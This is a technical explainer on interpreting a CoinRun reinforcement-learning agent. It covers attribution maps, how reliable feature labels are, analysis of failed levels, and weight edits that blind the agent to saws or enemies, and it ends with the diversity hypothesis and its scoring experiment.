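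Most of the labels describe scenery. Only four mention a coin, a saw or an enemy, the objects that bear most directly on the reward. The list is also incomplete, because each direction relies almost entirely on one channel and 16 directions therefore cover only about half of the layer. The lava in the chasms has no label, and neither do enemies moving left, although one of the four directions found by factorizing the attributions detected them. A missing label is therefore not evidence that the network ignores an object.

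### One example for every position

The search above doesn't use a patch's location on the screen, which is useful information because the character is always in the centre and the speed squares are always in the top left corner. A channel can serve one purpose in that corner and an unrelated one elsewhere. The network can distinguish these uses because its dense layers have separate weights for different parts of the screen.

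Hilton and colleagues visualized each direction one screen position at a time. For each position, the computer finds the screen on which the direction responds most strongly there, and copies the patch at that position. It limits how often it can reuse the same screen. The patches form a mosaic laid out like a game screen, and the mosaic is transparent wherever even the strongest response is weak.

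For the coin direction, most of the left half of the mosaic is transparent, because the coin is never to the left of the character. The top left corner, however, contains white squares. The coin direction also responds strongly to the square for horizontal speed when it is white, meaning that the character is running right at full speed.

Summing the coin channel's attribution over the whole screen could therefore combine the effect of a visible coin with the effect of the character running fast. Both might raise the value estimate, so a researcher could credit a positive total to a coin even when the character's speed caused it. Only the location of the attribution can show which of the two is responsible. Location could also help with the label "agent or enemy moving right", since a response in the centre of the screen usually comes from the character.

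### When the strongest examples mislead

Both versions of the search show only the strongest responses, which may not be typical. Every example patch for the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contains a saw, but during play the direction often responds to platforms with no saw on them.

This can happen whenever a saw increases a response that platforms already cause. For example, an invented direction might have an activation of 1 at a platform alone, 4 at a platform with a saw, and 0 elsewhere. Among 10,000 positions, 950 show a platform alone and 50 show a platform with a saw. We can compare two possible labels for this direction.

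| Label | Fits the 50 strongest patches | Fits all active positions | Correlation with the activation over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 100% | 5% | 0.68 |
| Platform | 100% | 100% | 0.86 |

All 50 of the strongest patches fit both labels, and a person would probably choose the saw label because the saw stands out. An attribution map with that label would then mark a saw in 950 places where there is none.

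A label can also be too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe a neuron that responds only to pets. Among pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active for the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit those three pictures, so both labels get a perfect score when checked against the active pictures alone. The researchers then tested 18 ways of scoring labels by deliberately spoiling correct labels. When they doubled the number of pictures a label covered by adding random wrong ones, the score based only on active inputs never dropped, while correlation over all inputs dropped in more than 99% of cases.

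In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to judge labels for 200 neurons in two photograph classifiers, and measured how well each label predicted its neuron's activation across the whole range of images. Labels from the best of five automatic methods had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with the neurons' activations. That method was the only one designed to explain the full range of activations, and the researchers think the others did worse partly because their labels were too specific. CoinRun has far fewer kinds of object than a collection of photographs, so its labels may well be better, but Hilton and colleagues did not score them in this way.

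Labels for the internal features of language models can completely fail to predict what activates those features. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, seem to be based on the texts that activate each feature most. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports on a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

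*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists further reasons for caution. People tend to find concepts they already know, even if the network uses others. Their interpretations also depend on which examples they see. Human judges gave dramatically different meanings to the same direction in the language model BERT when the examples came from different datasets. The examples for the CoinRun agent come from its own play, and because it rarely fails, few of them will show things going badly.

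Sharkey and colleagues warn that the examples that most strongly activate an arbitrary direction often suggest a plausible meaning for it. Olah and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons can also seem meaningful, though less often than single neurons do. A convincing set of patches is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit. This is less of a concern in CoinRun, because the factorization mostly picked out single channels, which later layers take as separate inputs. But a single channel can still serve two functions, as the coin channel does.

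It is easier to tell what a feature detects from images that activate it weakly as well as strongly than from the strongest examples alone. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) showed a language model example images for a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. On photographs of birds, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the strongest examples and 73.0% when it also saw weak ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images reconstructed with the feature turned up or down raised accuracy to 74.8%. Weak examples are less useful when two properties nearly always occur together, because few images show one without the other.

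A more direct test is to make new images that match the label and see whether the neuron responds. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with an image generator in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. The images that activated one neuron most strongly suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the first label activated the neuron at a rate of 26%, compared with 98% for the second. Labels from six earlier methods had average activation rates between 45% and 58%.

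The 16 labels come only from ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin direction's strongest patches would look the same whether it responded to any coin or only to a coin beside a wall. Researchers can test which is true by changing the game to produce new images.

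## Explaining misjudged values and failed levels frame by frame

Once the feature directions have labels, a researcher can follow the value estimate through a whole level and look for what changed it. Hilton and colleagues built an interactive viewer for this and used it to study levels that the agent failed and moments when its value estimate was wrong.

### The interface

The viewer repeats the attribution for every frame of a recorded run. It shows the screen beside two overlays, one for positive and one for negative attribution. Each feature direction has its own colour, and a legend pairs each colour with example patches. Pointing at a legend entry isolates that direction. Users can step through the run with video controls and see the value estimate over time and the action the agent took at each frame.

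With a single overlay, neighbouring positive and negative attributions of the same direction would partly cancel when the display smooths them out.

Attribution explains changes between frames more fully than it explains a single screen. The attributions on one screen leave out the large constant F(0), but that constant is the same for every screen, so it drops out when we compare two frames:

V(x₂) − V(x₁) = (sum of attributions on x₂) − (sum of attributions on x₁)

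If the value estimate jumps, the changes in attribution account for the whole jump, apart from the error of the ten-point approximation. Some of that change may fall outside the named directions.

Explaining a failed level also involves the actor, since the critic doesn't choose actions. Integrated gradients works for any output of the network, so it can split the score of an action such as "jump" in the same way as it splits the critic's value.

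### Three failed levels

The agent fails about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues looked at a few of these failures and could usually work out what had gone wrong. They describe three that they call "cherry-picked", so the examples show some kinds of failure but not how often each kind occurs.

"Understanding RL Vision" traces many failures to the network's lack of memory. The network computes the value estimate and the action probabilities from the current screen alone, so two runs that arrive at the same screen by different routes get identical outputs.

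In one failed level, the character is in mid-air when a moving enemy passes in front of a saw and hides it. The agent steers too far to the right. When the saw comes back into view, it is too late to avoid a collision, because the left and right buttons have less effect in the air than on the ground. An agent with memory could have remembered the saw from earlier frames.

Better object detectors would not have helped, because no saw was visible on the screen. Suppose one in every 100 screens like this one hides a saw that kills the character, and the agent's value on the other 99 is 0.95. The best possible estimate from the screen alone is then 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. A critic that outputs 0.94 is correct on average, but its estimate is far too high for the one level with the saw.

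In another level, the agent jumps towards a platform but doesn't move far enough to the right to land on it. The view is always centred on the character, so it rises with the jump and the platform drops off the bottom of the screen. The two squares in the corner still show the character's speed, but nothing on screen shows where the platform is.

The remaining failure comes from the two functions of the "down" button. Pressing "up" makes the character jump only after the next action that isn't "up", and pressing "down" immediately afterwards cancels the jump. But "down" also makes the character step off a box. The agent pressed it while standing on a box, which Hilton and colleagues interpret as an attempt to delay a jump, and the character stepped down onto an enemy. The role of memory is less clear here, because the effect of "down" depends partly on the previous action, which isn't available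 to the network unless the screen reveals it, but the box was visible.

Chance often contributes as well, because the agent sometimes samples an action to which the policy gives a low probability. If a policy gave a fatal action a probability of one in 20,000 at every step, it would fail about one in 200 levels that last 100 steps through sampling alone. The exploration term in PPO's objective discourages the policy from reducing the probability of such actions to zero.

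Hilton and colleagues chose a network without memory so that they would not have to visualize several frames at once. Cobbe and colleagues had tried replacing the speed squares drawn on the screen, either by giving the network several recent frames together or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Agents learned adequately either way, but they learned faster and coped better with new levels when they had the squares. The squares show the character's speed, the one fact about the past that playing the game constantly requires, but leave out facts that matter less often, such as the presence of a saw that has just disappeared. Stacking a few frames would help with the hidden saw only if one of them showed it.

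### Using the advantage to find errors

The critic's predictions are accurate on most frames of most levels, so watching recordings is a slow way to find its mistakes. Hilton and colleagues searched for them with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the formula PPO uses to estimate each action's advantage during training.

Schulman and colleagues build it from estimates that look different distances ahead. The k-step estimate adds up the rewards actually received over the next k steps, uses the critic's prediction for everything after that, and subtracts the critic's original prediction:

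A⁽ᵏ⁾ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

GAE is a weighted average of these estimates in which each counts λ times as much as the one before:

GAE = (1 − λ)(A⁽¹⁾ + λA⁽²⁾ + λ²A⁽³⁾ + …)

Expanding this gives the sum of temporal-difference errors δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + … from the account of training. Hilton and colleagues kept the training settings, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so an error's weight is multiplied by 0.949 at each step and halves about every 13 steps.

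An unusually high or low score means either that something unexpected happened or that the critic's prediction was wrong. These two cases produce different patterns of scores. The table gives the scores for three invented events, assuming that the critic's estimates are otherwise consistent from step to step.

| Event | Score 20 steps earlier | Score one step earlier | Score at the event |
|---|---|---|---|
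| Estimate 0.03 too high for one frame | +0.0006 | +0.0015 | −0.03 |
| Estimate 0.09 too low for one frame | −0.0017 | −0.0045 | +0.09 |
| Death when the estimate was 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.90 | −0.95 |

A death lowers the scores of many earlier actions, while a misjudgement that lasts one frame affects almost only that frame's score. If the value estimate drops for one frame and then recovers, the action at that frame gets a high score rather than a low one, as though it had rescued the character from danger.

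An extreme score alone doesn't prove that the critic made a mistake, so someone still has to look at the frame. Even with a perfect critic, individual scores would vary with luck and with the actions the agent sampled, and only their average would be zero.

The search also can't find a mistake that never leads to a wrong prediction. In ordinary levels, a critic that relied on the end wall and ignored the coin would get the same scores as one that responded to the coin.

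### Two false detections

Hilton and colleagues found a couple of cases in which the network detected an object that wasn't on the screen. They call these hallucinations.

In one example, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. According to the attribution, the rise came from the coin direction, which was responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. With a discount of 0.999, a coin the agent is certain to take is worth 0.95 at about 51 steps away and 0.98 at about 20. Seeing a coin can therefore raise the estimate because the end of the level is near, even if the agent was already almost sure to get there. The wall may also have contributed if the coin direction responds to yellow things beside walls, but one frame can't show whether the shape would have had the same effect elsewhere.

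In the other case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The character, which was grey-blue in this level, was crouching against a mottled background, and the saw direction responded to it. A real saw was also on the screen, but the negative attribution around the character was larger. If the expected delay stayed the same, the estimated chance of finishing fell by about a tenth, which is a large drop for an agent that fails one level in 200. The drop may have been so large because the false saw was at the centre of the screen, where a real saw would be touching the character.

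This frame is harder to interpret than the one with the false coin because most directions had large attributions of both signs, which was unusual. The saw direction may be the main cause of the drop without explaining all of it.

Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did. A longer one might have, because the actor and the critic use the same layer of features.

Frame-by-frame explanations are easy to produce but hard to check. Atrey and colleagues found that 40 of the 46 claims in their survey of saliency maps were made by reasoning backwards from a map to what the agent must have learned. One of their examples of an unfalsifiable claim is that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, which closely resembles "the agent was mistaken for a saw". They recommend naming the object, the internal feature and the resulting behaviour, so that an experiment could contradict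 the claim.

The two CoinRun accounts come closer to meeting this standard, since each specifies a direction, a position and a change in the estimate on a particular frame. A researcher could test them by painting over the yellow-brown shape, which should bring the first estimate back to about 95%, and by recolouring the character, which should bring the other back to about 94%. Without such a test, each explanation rests on the map and the label of the direction. A plausible explanation can still mislead. Maier and colleagues recall that Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose design they knew completely, and got results that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip is organised.

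For the saw detector, Hilton and colleagues did go further, by removing it from the network and counting the collisions.

### Why a saw lowers the estimate

CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin and has no penalties, yet saws and enemies usually get negative attribution. A hazard can lower the value only by making the agent less likely to reach the coin or slower to get there.

Suppose a screen without a saw has a value of 0.95, and adding a saw gives the agent a 4% chance of dying. The value becomes 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, a loss of 0.038, although the agent never receives a negative reward. If the agent can avoid the saw safely by waiting 20 steps, the value becomes 0.999²⁰ × 0.95 = 0.931, a loss of 0.019.

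In a different game, touching a saw might also subtract 1 point. The 4% risk would then reduce the value by a further 0.04, to 0.872. Attribution would give the saw a negative contribution in both games. The output doesn't distinguish a lost coin from a penalty, because the method divides the value estimate among features of the screen, not among sources of reward. Hilton and colleagues could interpret negative attribution as a lower chance of finishing the level because they knew that the coin was the only reward. This is the closest their study comes to connecting a feature with a source of reward, and they inferred the connection from the game's rules.

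A hazard is bad for an agent only if continuing the episode would bring it positive reward. In CoinRun this is always true while the agent can still reach the coin, because the game has a single reward that is never negative. In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent without memory on this game. Stepping into lava ends the episode without a penalty, as touching a saw does in CoinRun, and 69% of the agent's episodes ended this way. Just before the agent stepped in, its value estimate was negative in about 72% of cases, usually because food, water or energy was running out and it was about to lose health. Ending the episode is worth zero,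 which is better than a negative expected return. When they retrained the agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it stopped stepping into lava.

Naderi and colleagues also tested their critic on thousands of screens selected by a fixed rule, instead of a few chosen by hand. In Crafter, an agent can mine a diamond only if it carries an iron pickaxe. They took the moment just before the agent first collected a diamond in each episode, leaving out cases where it had the materials to make another pickaxe. Then they removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both, and kept everything else the same. If the critic's estimate reflects the reward the agent can get from the diamond, it should be highest when both are present, and it was in 95.6% of 3,483 cases. A critic that merely associated diamonds with reward would have raised its estimate for a diamond the agent couldn't mine.

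The researchers also used the rules in this test, to work out which screen should have the highest value. But they stated the expected order in advance, and the critic could have failed to match it. The result covers only diamonds that the agent was about to collect, and the researchers replaced each diamond with stone, which the agent can also mine.

A similar test in CoinRun could place the same saw ahead of the character on some screens and behind it on others. A saw behind no longer stands between the character and the coin. If the critic lowers its estimate because the agent might not reach the coin, the saw ahead should lower it much more than the saw behind.

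## Editing weights to make the agent blind to a hazard

Hilton and colleagues tested two of their labels by editing the network's weights instead of the screen. They made one copy of the agent unable to use its saw detector, and another unable to use its detector for enemies moving left. They then ran each copy on 10,000 levels and counted its deaths from each cause. If the labels are right, each copy should die more often from the hazard it can't detect, and no more often from anything else.

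Both detectors are feature directions found by factorizing the value attributions at layer 2b. The edit involves no further training, so the rest of the network cannot learn to compensate for what was removed.

### Removing a direction from the weights

At each position on the screen, layer 2b outputs 32 activations, one per channel. Write them as a list a, and the feature direction as a list v of 32 weights. The product v·a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The part of a that points along v is then (v·a / ‖v‖²) v, where ‖v‖² stands for v·v. Subtracting this part leaves

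a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v = Pa, with P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and vvᵀ is the 32 by 32 matrix of products of v's entries. The remainder, Pa, contains none of the feature, because v·(Pa) = v·a − v·a = 0. P leaves any list at right angles to v unchanged.

Applying P to the activations every time the network runs would be an activation edit. Hilton and colleagues built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a, instead. This layer looks at a 5 by 5 block of positions. For each position in the block it has a 32 by 32 matrix K, which converts the 32 input channels into contributions Kᵀa to the 32 output channels. The edit replaces every K with PK. Since P is symmetric,

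(PK)ᵀa = KᵀPa

so the new weights give the same output for the original activations as the old weights would have given for activations without the feature. The edit changes up to 25,600 weights and leaves all the other layers alone.

An invented layer with three channels, for coins, saws and platform edges, shows what P does. Let v = (0.1, 1, 0.1), a direction made up almost entirely of the saw channel. Then ‖v‖² = 1.02, and the rows of P are approximately

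(0.99, −0.10, −0.01), (−0.10, 0.02, −0.10), (−0.01, −0.10, 0.99)

| Position shows | Activations (coin, saw, edge) | After applying P | After deleting the saw channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw on a platform edge | 0, 2, 1 | −0.21, −0.06, 0.79 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Coin on a platform edge | 2, 0, 1 | 1.97, −0.29, 0.97 | 2, 0, 1 |

Both operations remove almost all of the saw signal and keep most of the rest. The projection also produces small negative numbers, which layer 3a never received in training. If v were exactly (0, 1, 0), the last two columns would be identical.

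The actual directions were each close to a single channel, so the edit was roughly equivalent to zeroing the 800 weights that read one input channel. The edited weights receive activations after the pooling step between layers 2b and 3a, while the factorization used activations from before it. This difference matters little here because pooling treats each channel separately, so deleting a single channel has the same effect before or after pooling.

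### What killed the edited agents

Hilton and colleagues sorted the failed levels by the object the character hit. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed for each reason.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw detector removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

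Without the saw detector, the agent died at a saw in 1,276 levels instead of 37, but its other failures did not increase. Damage to something more general, such as the timing of jumps, should also have increased deaths from enemies. The direction also can't be essential for finding platforms, because the last column, which includes falls into chasms, stayed level. These comparisons involve very small numbers, though, and the drop in deaths from enemies moving right, from 12 levels to 8, is small enough to be due to chance.

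The other edit increased deaths from left-moving enemies from 16 levels to 469 and did not change deaths from saws. Each edit increased one kind of collision that the other did not affect, so the two serve as controls for each other. This is better evidence for the labels than the example patches are.

The enemy edit was less precise than the saw edit. The number of levels in which an enemy moving right killed the agent rose from 12 to 97, far more than chance could explain. Hilton and colleagues write that the edits had "no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities", which fits the enemy edit only if avoiding enemies in either direction counts as one ability. They point out that enemies can turn round, so an enemy might walk left towards the character, unseen by the network, and reverse just before the collision. But the direction removed from the weights might also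 help the network detect enemies moving right. Recording which way each enemy was walking in the frames before the collision would help separate these explanations.

The test counts only failed levels, so if an edit made the agent hesitate or take longer to reach the coin, the table would not show it as long as the agent still finished. The test also measures only lost ability. Hilton and colleagues list whether editing can improve an agent as an open question.

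### How blind the agent became

An agent that never saw a saw would still survive some levels, because some levels have few saws and a jump made for another reason can clear one by luck. To find out how badly such an agent would do, Hilton and colleagues ran the original network on a version of the game that keeps the saws in place but doesn't draw them. The agent died at a saw in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore achieved

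(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 0.39

or about 39% of the effect of hiding the saws completely. They made no such comparison for enemies, so there is no way to tell whether 4.69% is close to the maximum.

The 39% is a share of the extra deaths, not the share of saws that the edited network misses. The network might detect every saw a little later, or miss some kinds of saw entirely and detect the rest as before. Either change would kill the agent in some levels and not in others.

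When the saws are invisible, the original agent is also killed by enemies in fewer levels, 10 instead of 28. Part of the reason must be that saws more often kill the character before it reaches the enemies further along.

No connection bypasses layer 2b, so the network must get its remaining information about saws from that layer's other channels. Two possible sources are the directions labelled "buzzsaw obstacle" and "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" in Hilton and colleagues' longer list of 16.

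They briefly tried repeating the edit. Each round needs a new direction, because reusing the same one would do nothing (PP = P). They could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. At about 50% blindness, the agent dies at saws in roughly 16% of levels.

Channels that respond to more than one object could limit this kind of editing. Suppose channel A responds only to saws and channel B responds to both saws and platforms, so that a saw produces the activations (2, 1) and a platform produces (0, 1). Deleting A leaves (0, 1) for the saw, so the network still detects an object but can't distinguish it from a platform. Deleting B as well hides both the saw and the platform.

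Projecting out the single direction (2, 1) would work better in this example. It reduces the saw to (0, 0), while the platform becomes (−0.4, 0.8) and keeps about 89% of its length. The direction (2, 1) is the change in activations that a saw causes, and a researcher could estimate it by averaging that change over pairs of screens with and without a saw. NMF did not find such a direction in CoinRun because it mostly picked out single channels.

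Researchers have compared single and repeated projection for removing gender information from word representations. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced the repeated version, which fits a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection protected against linear classifiers as well as 35 rounds of the repeated method did. The single projection also disturbed the rest of the representation less, as measured by how often the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words changed.

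Neither strategy guarantees that a game agent becomes blind to the hazard. *Null It Out* acknowledges that a non-linear classifier may still recover the removed property, and the layers after 2b are non-linear, so they may recover it too. Similarly, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited activations in eleven channels that track the goal of a maze and concluded that the network also tracked the goal in other ways.

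### The missing measurement of the value estimate

Collisions depend on the agent's actions, so the counts measure the edit's effect on the actor. Hilton and colleagues chose the directions because they affected the critic's output, yet removing them made the agent hit saws and enemies. This is evidence that the actor and the critic use the same detectors, and it gives some support for using value attributions to explain behaviour.

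The critic also receives its input through layer 3a, so the edit changes the value estimate too, though Hilton and colleagues did not report by how much. Their experiment confirms that the saw direction carries information about saws and that the actor relies on it, but it does not test how much the direction contributes to the value estimate. If attribution assigned −0.05 to a saw, the collision counts would be the same whether the correct figure was −0.05 or −0.01.

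The check would take little extra work, because Hilton and colleagues published the weights of the edited networks and already had a way to hide saws. One could render a set of screens with and without their saws and measure how much each saw lowers the value estimate in the original and edited networks. If a saw lowered the original network's estimate by 0.04 and the edited network's by 0.01, the removed direction would have supplied three quarters of the critic's response to the saw. This share may differ from the 39% for the actor, because the two outputs can weight the remaining detectors differently.

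The result might also disagree with the attribution without either being wrong. Suppose a critic has two saw detectors with activations s₁ and s₂, and either is enough to lower its estimate:

V = 0.9 − 0.1 · min(s₁ + s₂, 1)

With both detectors at 1, the value estimate is 0.8, down from 0.9 when both are at 0. Integrated gradients from that zero baseline attributes −0.05 to each detector, which accounts for the whole drop. But removing one detector leaves the estimate at 0.8, because the other is enough to cause the drop on its own. The results differ because attribution splits the drop between the detectors, while the edit measures the effect of removing only one. They could also differ in the CoinRun network, which evidently has more than one way to detect saws.

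Naderi and colleagues measured the critic's response directly in Crafter. They could change single objects exactly, because their agent receives a list of the objects around it instead of an image. Besides the test with diamonds, they calculated how much the critic's estimate rises when water is nearby. If the estimate reflects what water is for, the rise should be positive and largest when the character is both thirsty and in poor health. In 82% of cases, the rise with health at 2 and the water reserve at 0 (both out of 9) was larger than with either or both full. The figure for food was 83%.

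These results describe the critic as a whole and don't identify the features that produce them. Hilton and colleagues' edit isolates a feature, but they didn't measure the critic's response. Running a test like the Crafter one before and after a weight edit would show how the edited feature affects that response.

### Replacing a saw with a box

Unlike Hilton and colleagues' agent, a recurrent agent has a hidden state, a list of activations that it updates at every step. Editing a recurrent agent's weights can change what it carries forward as well as what it detects now. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), for example, compares a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a "weight-steered" copy of it.

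The main attempt to trace causes across many time steps in CoinRun is *Saliency as causality*, an undated, unfinished draft. It comes from a project by Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research questions. Gradients can trace causes inside a network, but an agent's actions also affect its later activations through the game. For example, if the agent jumps, the next screen looks different. Gradients can't trace these effects from one time step to the next because ordinary game code isn't differentiable.

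They solved this by training a neural network to imitate the game. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses a recorded sequence into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and learns to reconstruct the sequence from it. The part that reconstructs the sequence contains a recurrent simulator of CoinRun and the agent itself. The simulator produces a screen, the agent picks an action, and the simulator uses that action to produce the next screen. The agent's weights stay fixed while the simulator learns. When the team replaced the agent with an untrained one, or with a rule that always jumped right, the simulated game still behaved roughly as it should.

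Because the whole loop is differentiable, Chiswick and colleagues could adjust the latent vector to generate sequences with a chosen property. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) had already used a learned generator this way to produce single frames, including frames where the agent could expect a very high or very low reward. The team extended this to sequences, generating some in which the value estimate stayed high or low and others in which it rose or fell between the first half and the second.

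Most single hidden units responded to a mixture of things, which made them hard to interpret. The team therefore looked for directions in the hidden state with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that account for most of the variation in activity. They describe directions for saws, boxes, chasms and chasms with an island in the middle, among others. In one simulated sequence, the character jumps over a saw at the 20th step. According to the gradients, the saw direction contributed to that jump.

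To test these labels, the team swapped directions. Whenever the hidden state was about to move in the saw direction, they moved it in the box direction instead. The draft gives no formula, but the swap resembles the weight edit with one term added. If Δh is the change in the hidden state at one step, and s and b are the saw and box directions, each scaled to length 1, the altered change is

Δh′ = Δh − (s·Δh) s + (s·Δh) b

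The first two terms are the projection that Hilton and colleagues used, and the last adds a box signal as strong as the saw signal that was removed. Unlike their edit, which changed the weights, the swap changes activations while the agent plays.

A swap tests more than a deletion. An agent that is blind to saws should run into them, while an agent that treats saws as boxes should jump onto them, because boxes are safe to land on. According to the draft, the altered agent jumped onto saws "much more often".

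The draft has only placeholders instead of statistics on deaths at saws and landings on boxes. It doesn't give the number of sequences, the size of the increase or the result of substituting an unrelated direction as a control. The deaths seem to come from simulated sequences, not from CoinRun itself. The team made all backgrounds black to simplify the simulator's task, and the simulated games sometimes continued after the character reached the coin. The simulated agent always took its most probable action instead of sampling.

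The draft's explanation of the other swap doesn't match its description. The team replaced the direction for a chasm with an island by the direction for a plain chasm, and the agent fell into chasms much more often. The draft says this is expected if the agent "thought" it would land on an island. But that explanation fits the reverse swap, in which a plain chasm produces the signal for an island. Either the draft describes the swap backwards or its explanation is wrong, and we can't tell which without the missing figures.

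The saw swap suggests that the hidden state contains a direction the actor uses to decide where it is safe to land, but this evidence is much weaker than a test on 10,000 levels per agent in the actual game. The draft also doesn't report how either swap affected the value estimate, although the team could have measured this with sequences from its simulator.

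## Training variety and whether the features can be read

The coin, saw and enemy detectors all come from an agent that encountered new levels throughout training. When Hilton and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of 100 levels, its features were much harder to interpret. They suspected that variety in the training data helps make features readable, and proposed a general conjecture that they call the diversity hypothesis.

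### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction "if and only ..." at that level. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training. In CoinRun, the levels of abstraction, from low to high, include small patterns of coloured pixels, objects and their positions, and the way a situation unfolds over several moves.

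The hypothesis that varied training produces readable features came from where those features appeared in the network. They were in layer 2b, which locates objects, and the layout of objects is what varies in the game. The generator that Cobbe and colleagues built changes the layout of each level, but it uses a small stock of pictures and the rules of movement never change. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and later ones responded to mixtures of object combinations that the researchers found hard to decipher. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from one network on one game and could have other causes. For example, each position in layer 2b covers a much larger patch of the screen than a position in the first layer, which may suit objects better.

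The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is general enough to have a short description. An agent that replays the same 100 levels doesn't need general features. If it must jump over a saw at one spot in level 37, a feature that responds to the scenery there works as well as a saw detector, but people can describe that feature only by listing the places where it responds.

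Hilton and colleagues are more cautious about the "if" direction, that varied training leads to readable features. They don't expect it to hold strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task. But they expect it to hold very often in practice, because they think lack of variety is usually what stops a network from generalizing.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from features that generalize to features that people can read. A detector for a telltale pair of pixels could work in every level and still mean nothing to a person. Random sprites had not made the constructed images any clearer, so Hilton and colleagues also concluded that variety may need to be judged relative to what the task requires.

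### Scoring the features

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels, from 100 levels to 100,000. They tested every agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 drawn from the full range. Two researchers separately scored eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. Attribution to background objects, for example, lowered its score.

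Every agent completed more than 99.3% of its training levels. The table gives averages for the rest.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
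| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Nearly all of the rise in the share of readable features happens between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels. Performance on new levels starts to improve earlier, from 63% to 74% between 100 and 1,000 training levels, while the share of readable features stays low.

The scores are noisy, and the two researchers differed by an average of 17 percentage points on the same agent. They disagreed most about one of the 100-level agents, which one researcher scored at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. Without the higher score, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%.

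Hilton and colleagues point out two flaws in their procedure. Scorers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the graph of its value estimate is smoother when it has trained on few levels. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, but might have continued if the early scores had been flat, which biases the procedure towards finding a trend. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the rise from 14% to 85% is several times larger than the typical disagreement between scorers, so these flaws are more likely to have exaggerated the trend than to have created it.

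A deeper problem is that the scores partly measure whether an agent relies on the same things a person would. An agent might use a background block to recognise where it is in a level, and attribution to that block would then be correct. The feature would still score lower, because a person who knows the game expects backgrounds not to matter.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of training variety on readability from the effect of generalization, because changing the number of levels changed both the agents' skill on new levels and their features. An agent that generalized well after training on only a few levels would help to show which of the two matters.

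The 63% of new levels that the 100-level agents completed probably includes many that need little skill. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that pressing buttons at random scored 3.28 out of 10 on new levels of Procgen's CoinRun, which means reaching the coin in about a third of them. The policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained on blank images reached it in about half. These baselines may differ in the original game, which Hilton and colleagues used.

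A small gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels isn't enough to show that it has learned general features. Keshari trained CoinRun agents for only 8 million steps, and they scored 5.72 on new levels, 0.02 below their score on training levels. The gap was small because they had not mastered the training levels either. Hilton and colleagues' agents had mastered theirs, so a gap in their scores does indicate memorisation.

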